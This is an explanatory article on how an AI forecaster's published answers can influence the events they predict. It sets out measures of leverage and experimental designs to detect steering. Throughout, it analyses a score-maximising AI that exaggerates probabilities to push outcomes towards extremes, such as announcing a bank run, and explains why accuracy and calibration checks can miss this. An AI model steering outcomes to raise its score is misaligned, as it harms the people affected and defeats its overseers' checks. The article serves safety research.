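# How to give an AI answerer a graded, measurable influence on how its questions resolve

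## Background: when an answer changes what it is about

An AI answerer is an AI system that acts in the world only by answering questions. Older writing on AI safety calls such a system an oracle AI, which *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) defines in the same way. The design is attractive because people still make every decision about what to do. But people read answers in order to act on them, so an answer can still change events, including the one it is about.

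Forecasting is the easiest place to study this, because the answer is a number that can later be checked against what happened. AI forecasters have also become good enough to act on, and the better their record, the more people will change their plans in response to their forecasts. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, a 2026 report on a running test of forecasting skill, found the leading systems about level with superforecasters, people with exceptional records of prediction. In the summer 2026 contest on the forecasting platform Metaculus, ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, could not distinguish that gap from chance. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, goes further and says that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional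 questions.

### Question, answer, resolution, score

The template for forecasting questions in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) requires the exact conditions for judging the outcome, a date, and a source that will settle the matter. "Will the bank be in trouble?" has none of these, but it can be replaced with "Will the bank suspend withdrawals by 30 June, according to the central bank?", which has all three.

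The experimenter then gives the question to the answerer. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) includes a prompt that gives a language model the question, some background, the resolution criteria, a research summary and today's date. The prompt asks for one scenario that ends in "no" and one that ends in "yes", reminds the model that the world usually changes slowly, and asks for a final probability between 0 and 100. When the question's date arrives, somebody consults the named source. This step, called resolution, settles which answer was correct and therefore the answerer's score.

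When a model is trained on its forecasting score, the choice of scoring formula evidently affects how it forecasts. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) describes an experiment with GPT-OSS-120b, an open-weight language model, on yes/no questions about politics, business, sport and other news. The score served as the reward, so training made high-scoring behaviour more likely. The experiment compared five scoring formulas and held the model, the data and the amount of training fixed. Most of the trained versions improved on the original, and the versions trained on the Brier score and the logarithmic score each did best on the score used to train them.

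All the questions in that experiment were about events that had already resolved, so nothing the model wrote could affect them. Training of this kind gives the answerer no leverage, where leverage means how much a question's outcome changes when the answerer's answer changes.

### Why the quadratic score rewards honesty

The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25, as *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) notes. It is more convenient here to turn the score over so that higher is better. If r is the stated probability and y the outcome, the quadratic score is

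1 − (r − y)².

Suppose an answerer is asked a yes/no question about whether a city council will approve a new bridge by the end of the year. The baseline probability, p, is the chance of the event if the answer had no influence. Here p is 0.7, and the answerer knows this when it considers what to say.

| Stated probability | Score if yes | Score if no | Average score when the chance is 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
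| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.7 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.70 |

Overstating the probability of approval gains a little when the council approves and loses a lot when it does not. Reporting the true probability gives the best average score, whatever that probability is. A scoring rule with this property is called proper, or strictly proper if no other answer scores as well on average. The logarithmic score is another example.

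A little algebra shows where the points go. If q is the actual probability of the event, the average score equals

1 − q(1 − q) − (r − q)².

The last term penalizes reporting anything other than q, so it is zero for an honest forecaster. The term q(1 − q) penalizes the event's unpredictability. It is largest for a coin toss and zero for a certainty, so an honest forecaster averages 0.75 when q is 0.5, 0.79 when q is 0.7, 0.91 when q is 0.9, and 1.00 when q is 1. Chances of 0.3, 0.1 and 0 give the same averages as 0.7, 0.9 and 1.

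An honest weather forecaster in a desert will therefore outscore an equally honest one on a changeable coast. This is perhaps unfair but harmless, since neither can affect the weather. It stops being harmless once the answer can change q, because a forecaster can then raise the score either by matching the probability more closely or by pushing it towards 0 or 1. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, a survey of predictions that affect their own targets, call these learning and steering. An answerer steers when it chooses an answer for its effect on the outcome rather than for its accuracy.

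### A forecast of a bank run

The classic example is the bank run in Merton's *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). The Last National Bank was sound in 1932 until a rumour spread that it was insolvent. Depositors who believed the rumour queued to withdraw their money, the queues convinced other depositors, and the bank failed. Merton argued that a public prediction about people becomes part of the situation they respond to, whereas predicting the return of Halley's comet does not change its orbit.

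Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, gave the bank run a formula. A newspaper's AI publishes the probability of a run, and readers use it in deciding whether to withdraw their savings. The actual probability then depends on the published one:

f(r) = r − 1.5(r − 0.1)(r − 0.6)(r − 0.9).

This f is a response function, which gives the event's actual probability for each possible answer. If the newspaper prints 0.3, the chance of a run is about 0.25, and if it prints 0.7, the chance is about 0.72.

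A response function can be plotted as a curve, with the stated probability on the horizontal axis and the actual probability on the vertical axis, both from 0 to 1. Wherever the curve meets the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right, the two probabilities are equal, so the answer is still accurate after it has had its effect. Such an answer is called a fixed point. The newspaper's response function has three, at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9.

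In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that an unbroken curve must meet the diagonal at least once. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner retell Simon's argument with a pencil. A line drawn from anywhere on the left edge of the square to anywhere on the right edge, without lifting the pencil or leaving the square, has to meet the diagonal. All three economists were replying to Oskar Morgenstern, another economist, who had argued in 1928 that published economic forecasts defeat themselves as a matter of principle.

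An accurate public forecast is therefore possible, but accuracy does not determine which forecast to publish. The newspaper's fixed points are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, and all three are honest answers. Their average quadratic scores are 0.91, 0.76 and 0.91. The middle answer scores lowest because it leaves the bank's fate most uncertain. The other two score the same, even though the bank will almost surely survive under one and almost surely fail under the other.

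The average score is highest when the newspaper prints 1.0, a certain run. This is not a fixed point, because the chance of a run then becomes 0.946, which is also the average score. The best score among the calm answers is about 0.92, for an answer near 0.03. An answerer that only maximised its score would therefore announce the collapse of the bank. The difference is small, and a slightly different curve could make the calm answer score higher, but the calculation would still leave out the depositors' losses.

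The quadratic score shares this problem with every other strictly proper scoring rule. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that for each such rule there is some response function, with a single fixed point, under which another answer scores higher than the accurate one. An earlier forum post by some of the same researchers, *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, explains the result using a betting market. A trader who already holds many contracts that pay out if a candidate wins will buy a few more at a loss if the purchase improves the candidate's chances, because the contracts they already hold become more valuable. The post also shows that the scoring rule affects which answer is favoured. Rules that treat "yes" and "no" alike favour the more extreme fixed point, but a proper rule can also be designed to always favour "yes".

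### Answers that fulfil or defeat themselves

The bank's curve bends, so a change in the newspaper's answer matters more in some places than in others. A straight line is easier to work with. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, wrote it as a blend of the answer and the baseline:

f(r) = αr + (1 − α)p.

The slope, α, is the change in the event's probability per unit change in the stated probability. It ranges from 0 (no leverage) to 1 (full leverage). In the bridge example, an answer of 0.9 leaves the chance of approval at 0.7 when α is 0, but raises it to 0.8 when α is 0.5 and to 0.9 when α is 1. As long as α is below 1, 0.7 is the only fixed point, so it remains the honest answer.

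The average score for answering 0.9 depends on the leverage. With no leverage, answering 0.9 scores 0.75 on average, 0.04 worse than the honest answer. At α = 0.5 it scores 0.83 on average, 0.04 better than the honest answer, even though it misses the actual chance by 0.1. The scoring formula is the same in both cases. Only the council's response has changed, perhaps because a confident forecast brings out the bridge's supporters.

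An answer is self-fulfilling when giving it moves the outcome closer to what it predicted. Merton used the term only for a belief that starts out false and becomes true, but the wider use is now common. Chan's example is a forecast of high inflation, which leads people to spend their money before it loses value and so pushes prices up. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, describe a bank that rates a borrower as risky and therefore charges a higher interest rate, which causes the borrower to default. In another of their examples, a forecast that a patient will probably die leads doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment.

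A self-defeating answer makes the outcome it predicts less likely. Merton called it the "suicidal prophecy" and discussed it only in a footnote. When a traffic service reports a clear road, drivers switch to it and the road fills up. When a hospital's model flags a patient as likely to be readmitted, the staff arrange extra care, and the patient stays well. In these cases the response function slopes downwards and α is negative. Chan also modelled a milder form of this effect in elections, where a forecast of a landslide leads the favourite's supporters to stay at home. Under his formula, with a baseline of 0.7, a forecast of 0.9 lowers the actual chance to about 0.57.

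Self-defeating answers can also leave the answerer with nothing accurate to say. Suppose the hospital arranges extra care whenever the stated risk is above 0.5, and readmission has a chance of 0.2 with the care and 0.7 without it. Any answer above 0.5 produces a chance of 0.2, and any other answer produces a chance of 0.7, so no answer is accurate. The pencil argument fails because the staff's rule makes the curve jump over the diagonal. In an experiment, a simulated hospital with a sharp cut-off would therefore make an honest answerer look inaccurate whatever it answered.

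### Why the influence has to come in degrees

So far we have discussed only what the score would reward. We need experiments to find out whether a trained model actually learns to steer the outcome. The obvious one compares a model whose answers have no influence with one whose answers decide the outcome. That comparison is worth making, but it leaves out most of what we would want to know.

Suppose two models answer the bridge question. The first outputs 0.7 when it has no leverage, and its answer rises with every increase in the slope α, reaching 1.0 at full leverage. The second outputs 0.7 at every slope up to 0.4 and 1.0 at every slope above that. An experimenter who tests only no leverage and full leverage gets 0.7 and 1.0 from both models and cannot tell them apart. But they call for different precautions. With the second model, a developer could keep the influence of its answers below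 the level where steering starts. The first model has no such level, so the developer would have to decide how much steering to accept. Most real answerers have partial leverage, because some people read their answers and others ignore them.

Steering is also hard to detect at full leverage. At α = 1 the event's probability equals the answer, so every answer is a fixed point. A model that answers 1.0 makes approval of the bridge certain, so its answer is true and earns a perfect score. Its accuracy can't show whether it chose the answer for its effect. At α = 0.5 the same answer produces a chance of 0.85, leaving a measurable gap of 0.15. Intermediate settings also allow a check against theory. Chan showed that the best-scoring answer shifts with the slope, so an experimenter can compare it with the model's answer at each setting.

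The experimenter therefore needs a dial, meaning a setting that raises or lowers leverage in known steps. There are three ways to build one. The most direct is to mix the answer into the outcome, so that the event's probability is a weighted average of the stated probability and the baseline, with weights the experimenter chooses. The second is to vary the live share, s, which is the fraction of scored episodes that are live, meaning that the answer can affect resolution. Setting s = 0 gives the older proposal of scoring only answers that nobody has read. The third is to add simulated actors, which are programs or language models that receive the answer and then act in a way that affects the outcome, and to vary how many there are or how strongly they react. With actors, the experimenter has to measure the slope because it is no longer set directly.

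## Choosing a unit of leverage

An experimenter has to choose a unit of influence before building a way to adjust it, because the same percentage can describe different amounts of control. If a developer says that its AI forecasts have "30% influence" on the council's vote about the bridge, this could mean that raising the stated probability by 10 percentage points raises the chance of approval by 3, that the forecasts can move the chance of approval by at most 30 points, or that 30% of councillors change their minds after reading one. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) uses a measure of the last kind, called the performative response rate. If m of n drivers change their route because an app predicts a traffic jam, the rate is m/n.

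### Slope at one answer, and the steepest slope

The slope at an answer r is the change in the event's probability divided by a very small change h in the answer:

slope at r = [f(r + h) − f(r)] / h.

For a straight line, the slope is α at every answer. For the curved bank-run function, the slope depends on the forecast the newspaper prints. It is 0.4 at a forecast of 0.1, about 1.2 at 0.6, and 0.64 at 0.9. Printing 0.61 instead of 0.60 therefore makes a run about 1.2 percentage points more likely.

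The slope limits how inaccurate a score-maximising answer can be. Oesterheld and colleagues proved a limit of this kind for strictly proper scoring rules in general. For a yes/no question under the quadratic score, the best-scoring answer satisfies

|r − f(r)| ≤ |slope at r| × |r − 0.5|.

No answer is more than 0.5 away from the middle, so the gap between the best-scoring answer and the actual probability is at most half the slope. At a slope of 0.2, the gap is at most 0.1. In simulations with straight-line responses, the largest gap equaled half the slope for slopes up to 0.5. At higher slopes, the largest gap shrank because the event's probability followed the answer closely.

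The steepest slope, which mathematicians call the Lipschitz constant, is the largest value of

|f(r) − f(r′)| / |r − r′|

over all pairs of different answers. For the bank it is about 1.25. A value below 1 guarantees that there is only one fixed point. It also means that a newspaper can find that point by repeatedly replacing its forecast with the probability the last one produced. The bank's value is above 1, and there the method depends on where the newspaper starts. From 0.55 its forecasts drift down to 0.1, and from 0.65 they drift up to 0.9.

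Research on performative prediction uses a more general version called ε-sensitivity. It comes from the field's founding paper, by Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020). A system is ε-sensitive if, for any two settings θ and θ′ of the model's parameters,

W(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε ‖θ − θ′‖.

Here D(θ) is the distribution of data that results from using the model with parameters θ, and ‖θ − θ′‖ is the distance between the two parameter settings. W is the Wasserstein or "earth mover's" distance, which is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves. For a yes/no question, W is the difference between the two probabilities of "yes". If we also treat the answer as the parameter, the smallest valid ε is the steepest slope of the probability of "yes" as a function of the answer.

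The value of ε depends on the units. Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues note in *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) that doubling the scale of the parameters halves ε. A language model has billions of parameters, and the distance between two settings of them is a poor guide to how different the answers will be. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a variant that measures the distance between predictions instead, which suits an answerer much better.

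The response function can also jump, in which case ε has no finite value. Farina and Perdomo (2026) point out in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* that jumps are common because people often act on a cutoff. The hospital that arranges extra care only above a stated risk of 0.5 is one example. Two predictions on either side of the threshold can be arbitrarily close while their outcomes stay a fixed distance apart, so the ratio grows without limit.

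### The reachable range

The reachable range avoids this problem because it ignores how close together the answers are:

R = largest f(r) − smallest f(r), over all permitted answers r.

The experimenter has to state which answers are permitted. A straight line with slope 0.3 has a reachable range of 0.3 if the answerer may give any answer from 0 to 1, but only 0.27 if it must stay between 0.05 and 0.95.

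Suppose a residents' group campaigns against the bridge only when the forecast is above 0.8, and the campaign cuts the chance of approval from 0.7 to 0.3. At the honest answer of 0.7, the slope is 0 because slightly higher or lower forecasts change nothing, but the reachable range is 0.4. Chan's formula for landslide forecasts in elections can have a steep slope even though its range is small. With a baseline of 0.7, the slope runs from +0.8 at an answer of 0 to −0.8 at an answer of 1, but the actual probability stays between 0.5 and 0.7.

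| Response | Slope at 0.7 | Steepest slope (size) | Reachable range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line, α = 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Campaign above 0.8 | 0 | no finite value | 0.4 |
| Chan's election, baseline 0.7 | −0.32 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Bank run | 1.12 | 1.25 | 0.87 |

The election has more leverage than the campaign when measured by slope, but less when measured by range. Only the straight line has the same value in every column.

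An answerer can still steer the outcome when the slope is 0 at the honest answer. Suppose the baseline chance of approval is 0.5, and the residents' group supports the bridge and campaigns if the answer is above 0.8, raising the chance to 0.9. Answers of 0.5 and 0.9 are both accurate, but the first scores 0.75 on average and the second 0.91. The slope is 0 at both answers, so the limit on inaccuracy holds, yet the answerer gains 0.16 by setting off the campaign. An experimenter who tested only small changes around 0.5 would miss this.

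Steering can't beat an accurate answer by more than the range, R. Changing the outcome of a yes/no question changes the quadratic score by at most 1, so moving the event's probability by R changes the average score by at most R.

### Performative power

An answerer can also have leverage over people's behaviour, whether or not that behaviour changes the event. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, proposed a measure of this for digital platforms such as YouTube:

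performative power = max over a of (1/N) Σ E[dist(z(u), z_a(u))].

The sum runs over N people. For each person u, z(u) is what that person does now and z_a(u) is what they would do if the system took action a. The function dist measures the distance between the two, such as the difference in minutes spent watching videos. E is the expected value, and the maximum is taken at the action that changes people most. For an answerer, the actions are the answers it could give.

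The result depends on the choice of people, actions and distance. Opposite changes do not cancel out. If a new ranking leads half the viewers to watch ten minutes more and the other half ten minutes less, total watching stays the same but performative power is at least ten minutes. This is a lower bound because some untested action might have a larger effect. For the same reason, the range an experimenter measures from a handful of answers may be narrower than the full reachable range.

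Performative power can differ greatly from leverage over the event. Say a council of fifteen is set to reject the bridge by eight votes to seven, and a confident forecast persuades one opponent to switch. Measured over the councillors' votes, performative power is 1/15, or about 0.07, but the reachable range is 1 because the forecast decides the outcome. If a forecast instead caused thousands of residents to write letters that changed nobody's vote, performative power over the residents would be high but leverage over the question would be zero.

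### Reinforcing and opposing influence

Influence is reinforcing when the slope is positive, as with a self-fulfilling answer, and opposing when it is negative, as with a self-defeating one. Neither ε nor performative power shows which kind it is, because both are computed from distances, which are never negative. In an example from Mendler-Dünner and colleagues, forecasting a longer trip keeps drivers away and so shortens the trip. If a route normally takes 30 minutes, an app predicts 40 and ε is 0.3, the actual time falls to 27 minutes. The slope is −0.3, but reporting only ε would give 0.3.

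The direction of influence changes which answer scores best. For the bridge, with its baseline of 0.7, a reinforcing slope of +0.3 makes 0.85 the best-scoring answer. The actual chance is then about 0.75, so the answerer scores best by exaggerating considerably. With an opposing slope of −0.3, the best answer is about 0.66, which slightly understates the actual chance of 0.71.

Some forecasts are meant to have an opposing influence on the outcome. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) discusses schools that predict graduation so that they can help the students least likely to graduate. As the help becomes more effective, more of these students graduate and the original predictions look less accurate.

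### Several answerers and several questions

When people see only an average of several forecasts, each forecaster has part of the leverage. Oesterheld and colleagues analyse a simple prediction market that publishes a weighted average of its traders' forecasts. A trader with weight w has a slope of w times the slope of the response to the published forecast. If four answerers have equal weight and that response has a slope of 0.8, each answerer has a slope of 0.2.

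This is reassuring only if the four answer independently. Copies of one model will tend to give similar answers, and if all four raise their forecasts together, the joint slope is 0.8. An experiment with several answerers should therefore record the joint slope as well as the individual slopes. Competition can also reduce leverage by giving people an alternative. In a model by Hardt and colleagues, even with only two firms, neither has any performative power if they offer perfect substitutes.

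An answer can also affect a question other than its own. In *Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (2022), competing navigation apps forecast demand, and the routes one app recommends change the demand the others are trying to predict. The same can happen when a single answerer has two questions. Suppose it must forecast both the council's bridge vote and whether a ferry company will close. The council ignores forecasts, but the ferry company reads them. The company has a 0.5 chance of closing if the bridge forecast is 0.7, and a 0.9 chance if the forecast is 0.9.

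Answering 0.9 on the bridge question lowers the expected score on that question from 0.79 to 0.75. But it also makes the ferry outcome more predictable, which raises the best expected score on the second question from 0.75 to 0.91. The answerer gains 0.12 overall, although its leverage over the vote is zero. An experimenter who measures only how each answer affects its own question will miss this incentive, but can detect it by measuring a table of slopes with a row for every outcome and a column for every answer.

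A question's wording also affects how much leverage its answer has. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) shows that a forecast can lose its influence on the target if the question specifies the right circumstances. If forecasts affect the vote only by setting off the residents' campaign, the answer has no leverage over the question "Will the council approve the bridge, given that the group campaigns?", though it can still affect whether the group campaigns.

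### Actual, believed and rewarded leverage

So far, f has described what actually happens after each answer. Oesterheld and colleagues mostly use f for what the forecaster believes will happen, though they add that for an AI system it can also be the real process that generates training outcomes. An experiment has to distinguish what the forecaster believes from what actually happens.

Actual leverage is how much the outcome changes when the experimenter changes only the answer. Believed leverage is how much the model expects the outcome to change. An experimenter can estimate this by asking the model how likely the event would be after each of several answers, although the model's stated beliefs may not match those that guide its behaviour. Rewarded leverage is the part of the answer's influence that training credits to the model. It can be zero even when actual leverage is high, because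 some training methods treat each outcome as fixed when they adjust the model.

The three can differ in simple ways. In this table, the model believes what the experimenter tells it, and "resolved questions" are about events that ended before training.

| Situation | Actual | Believed | Rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained and tested on resolved questions, told that the council reads its forecasts | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
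| Trained on resolved questions, tested on a council that reacts, told that its forecasts are private | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Trained and tested on a council that reacts, told so, with full credit for its effect | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If the model answers honestly in the second situation, that is no evidence that it would refrain from steering, because it doesn't know it can steer. If it exaggerates in the first, its answers change nothing, but the experimenter learns that it will try to steer when it thinks it can. A log of actual leverage alone would show no influence in the first situation and a passed test at 0.5 in the second. Experimenters should record all three figures, in the same unit, for every setting of the dial.

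### Which unit to report

For yes/no questions, the best choice is the signed slope at the honest answer together with the reachable range. The slope gives the direction of the influence and the effect of a small exaggeration, and the range limits the total gain from steering. When the response is a straight line and any answer from 0 to 1 is allowed, the range equals the size of the slope, so α is enough, which is a good reason to begin with straight-line dials. If the response jumps, the experimenter should also report the jump's location and size.

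Numerical questions need a unit of leverage that captures changes in predictability as well as changes in the average. Suppose a trip takes either 20 or 40 minutes with equal probability, but a forecast of 30 minutes spreads the traffic out so that the trip always takes exactly 30. The average is still 30 minutes, so a slope based on the average would be zero. Yet the expected squared error of a 30-minute forecast has fallen from 100 to 0, which is a large reward for steering. The earth mover's distance between the two distributions captures this change, at 10 minutes. The experimenter should report both the signed slope of the average outcome and the largest earth mover's distance between the outcome distributions that any two permitted answers produce. Dividing that distance by the outcome's usual standard deviation makes different questions comparable.

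When a question has many possible outcomes, such as which of five firms will build the bridge, the slope becomes a table showing how each stated probability affects each firm's chance. Researchers often reduce this table to its operator norm, the largest effect that a change of a given size can have. But the norm is a poor guide to misreporting. When Oesterheld and colleagues generated 948 random response functions with five outcomes, its correlation with the inaccuracy of the best-scoring answer was only 0.31.

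A better headline figure is the largest total variation distance between any two outcome distributions the answerer can produce. The distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in each outcome's probability. If one answer gives the five firms chances of 40, 30, 10, 10 and 10% and another gives them 60, 10, 10, 10 and 10%, the distance is 0.2. With only two outcomes, the largest distance equals the reachable range, so the experimenter can compare yes/no questions with questions that have more outcomes. The experimenter should also report the full table of slopes, because a single distance doesn't show which firm gained.

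## Mixing the answer into the outcome

The most direct dial uses the straight-line response from Chan, who calls it drift because the event's probability drifts towards the forecast. The experimenter chooses a baseline probability p and a slope α, the answerer states a probability r, and a computer sets the event's actual probability to

q = αr + (1 − α)p.

In an experiment the formula doesn't have to describe anybody's reaction, because the computer simply carries it out.

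### Running a question

Suppose the bridge question has a baseline of 0.7 and a slope of 0.3. The question includes enough background for the answerer to work out the baseline, for instance that the council has approved 70 of the last 100 similar projects. The answerer says 0.9. The computer calculates 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.76 and picks a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is below 0.76, the council approves the bridge. The computer then scores the answer against that outcome.

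Each answer needs a newly drawn outcome, because outcomes reused from an earlier model depend on what that model answered. If the earlier model always answered 0.9, the council would have approved the bridge 76% of the time. A new model trained on those outcomes would learn to answer 0.76, which is wrong because that answer makes the chance of approval only about 0.72. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) analyses this error for numerical forecasts. The extra loss grows with the square of the slope and with the average squared gap between the two models' predictions.

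### The best-scoring answer

To find out what the quadratic score rewards, let d be the exaggeration, r − p. The event's probability is then p + αd, and the gap between the answer and that probability is (1 − α)d. Putting both into the earlier formula for the average score, 1 − q(1 − q) − (r − q)², gives

average score = 1 − p(1 − p) + α(2p − 1)d − (1 − 2α)d².

The first part, 1 − p(1 − p), is an honest answerer's score. The term α(2p − 1)d is the gain from pushing the outcome further towards the side that is already more likely. The last term is the net penalty for exaggerating, which shrinks as the slope rises.

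For slopes below 0.5, the average score peaks at

r* = p + α(2p − 1)/(2 − 4α),

or at 0 or 1 if the formula gives a value outside that range. For the bridge, r* reaches 1 at a slope of 0.375 and stays there.

| Slope α | Best-scoring answer | Shift of the answer | Inaccuracy | Shift of the outcome | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.79 |
| 0.1 | 0.725 | 0.025 | 0.0225 | 0.0025 | 0.7905 |
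| 0.2 | 0.767 | 0.067 | 0.053 | 0.013 | 0.793 |
| 0.3 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.105 | 0.045 | 0.799 |
| 0.375 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.188 | 0.113 | 0.813 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.075 | 0.225 | 0.925 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 | 1.00 |

An honest answerer averages 0.79 in every row, so the last column also shows how much steering raises the score. At low slopes it adds almost nothing. With α = 0.1, the best answer beats the honest one by 0.0005 on average, and random variation in the simulated outcomes would hide that difference unless the experimenter tried each answer on roughly a million questions. A model might therefore stay honest at low slopes only because this noise hid the benefit of steering during training. The experimenter can remove the noise by rewarding the model with the average score, which the computer can calculate from q.

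Above a slope of 0.5, the last term of the formula changes sign and becomes a gain. For the bridge, once the slope passes about 0.58, the score has a peak at each end of the scale. At α = 0.8, predicting certain approval averages 0.94 and predicting certain rejection averages 0.86, both higher than the 0.79 that the honest answer averages. An answer of about 0.43 scores lowest. A model that starts below that point and improves in small steps will move down towards 0, so two training runs with the same settings could end at opposite extremes. At α = 1, the two extremes score the same.

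The formula describes a perfect score-maximiser, and a trained model may behave differently. In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2024) trained small networks to predict the results of eight possible actions. When training accounted for how the predictions affected the choice of action, the networks learned to steer the choice towards actions easier to predict. Other training methods settle on fixed points, which with this dial means answering 0.7 at every slope below 1.

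### Three ways to measure the response

The middle columns of the table measure the answerer's behaviour in three ways:

- shift of the answer = |r − p|
- inaccuracy = (1 − α)|r − p|
- shift of the outcome = α|r − p|

The shift in the outcome and the inaccuracy always add up to the shift in the answer. Most of an exaggeration is inaccurate at a low slope, but the outcome moves to match more of it as the slope rises, so that most of it becomes true at a high slope.

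Inaccuracy, the measure forecasters normally watch, is misleading here. It peaks at about 0.19, at a slope of 0.375, and then falls to zero, even though the answerer gives the same answer from 0.375 onwards and its effect on the council keeps growing. An experimenter who plotted only inaccuracy would wrongly conclude that steering was worst at moderate leverage and disappeared at full leverage. Calibration tests, which check whether events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time, have the same weakness. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that it is always possible to find predictions that pass demanding tests of this kind while shaping the outcomes.

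The shift of the outcome is the best measure of harm, since it is the change that affects other people. The shift of the answer is better for studying the model, because it doesn't contain the slope as a factor. Both should be calculated from the stated probabilities, which are much less noisy than the simulated votes. At α = 0.1, the best-scoring answer raises the chance of approval by 0.0025, and detecting that increase in the approval rate would take more than 100,000 votes.

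### Kinks that come from the score

Suppose an experimenter trains one model at each slope from 0.1 to 0.9 and plots their answers to the bridge question. If the models maximise their scores, the answers rise to 0.85 at a slope of 0.3, reach 1 at 0.4, and stay there. The models have the same goal at every slope. The curve bends because a probability can't exceed 1, but a reader could mistake the bend for a threshold between 0.3 and 0.4 at which models give up on accuracy.

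With a baseline of 0.5, the term α(2p − 1)d is zero, so exaggeration gains nothing at any slope below 0.5, and the best answer is the honest one. When the slope is just above 0.5, the best answer jumps to 0 or 1. A plot of this would look just like a plot of a model that behaves well until its influence passes a critical level.

The position of the bend depends on the baseline. For baselines of 0.5 or more, the best-scoring answer reaches 1 at

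α = 2(1 − p)/(3 − 2p),

which is 0.44 for a baseline of 0.6, 0.29 for 0.8 and 0.17 for 0.9. Baselines below 0.5 give the mirror image, with answers that fall to 0. The experimenter should therefore repeat the test with several baselines and plot each one separately. If the bend moves as the formula predicts, it comes from the score. If it stays at the same slope for every baseline, something in the model or its training is responsible. Averaging over baselines would blur the bends together and lose this information.

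Another check is to change the scoring rule. The logarithmic score gives an unlimited penalty to an answer of 1 that turns out wrong, so the best answer approaches 1 gradually as the slope increases. For the bridge, the best answer is about 0.79 at a slope of 0.3, 0.83 at 0.375 and 0.90 at 0.5. If a model still jumps to an extreme answer at a slope near 0.375 under this rule, it is not simply maximising its score.

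The model imagined earlier, which answers 0.7 at slopes up to 0.4 and 1.0 at higher slopes, also does not match the curve. At a slope of 0.3 it answers 0.7, although 0.85 would score better. Its threshold could reflect a real reluctance to exaggerate, or the reward at low slopes may have been too small for training to find.

### How inaccurate the best answer can be

For any question, the inaccuracy of the best-scoring answer is at most half the slope. Oesterheld and colleagues write this limit as α/√2 because they combine the errors in the probabilities of "yes" and "no" into one straight-line distance.

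For slopes α up to 0.5, a question's inaccuracy equals this limit of α/2 when its best answer first reaches 0 or 1. The bridge question's best answer does so at a slope of exactly 0.375, where the limit is 0.1875. Above 0.5, the largest possible inaccuracy falls as (1 − α)/2, so the worst case overall is 0.25, at a slope of 0.5.

The logarithmic score does better. *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* puts the score's largest inaccuracy at roughly a fifth of the slope, for slopes up to 0.5. At a slope of 0.25, predictions can be off by up to about 5 percentage points. However, when Chan compared the standard quadratic, logarithmic and spherical scores under drift, none of them kept the best answer closest to the truth at every baseline.

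### Questions with three or more outcomes

The mixing formula also works for questions with several outcomes, such as which of five firms will build the bridge. Each firm's chance becomes α times its stated probability plus (1 − α) times its baseline. Copying the formula from the literature requires care because α can have the opposite meaning. In one proof, Oesterheld and colleagues multiply the baseline, rather than the answer, by α, so α = 0 means full leverage.

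Under the quadratic score, the answerer gains by exaggerating how far each baseline is from an equal chance. For example, if the baselines for five outcomes are 40, 30, 10, 10 and 10% and the slope is 0.2, the best-scoring answer is about 46.7, 33.3, 6.7, 6.7 and 6.7%.

Real influence can be less orderly, since a higher stated probability for one firm might help or hurt any of the others. Oesterheld and colleagues simulated this with random tables of influence for five outcomes. Each column gives the chances that would follow if the answerer put all its probability on one outcome. They generated 1,000 tables and dropped 52 whose calculations took more than two minutes, leaving the 948 cases mentioned earlier. The best-scoring answer had a mean inaccuracy of 0.100 across these cases, with the middle half between 0.042 and 0.138. Overstating one firm's chance by 7 percentage points and understating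 another's by 7 gives an inaccuracy of about 0.1.

The theoretical limit was much less informative here than for yes/no questions, exceeding the actual inaccuracy by 0.40 on average. The fixed point's distance from equal chances correlated more strongly with inaccuracy (0.41) than the size of the influence did (0.31). Experimenters should therefore vary the baselines as well as the slope, because varying only the slope will miss a good part of what drives misreporting.

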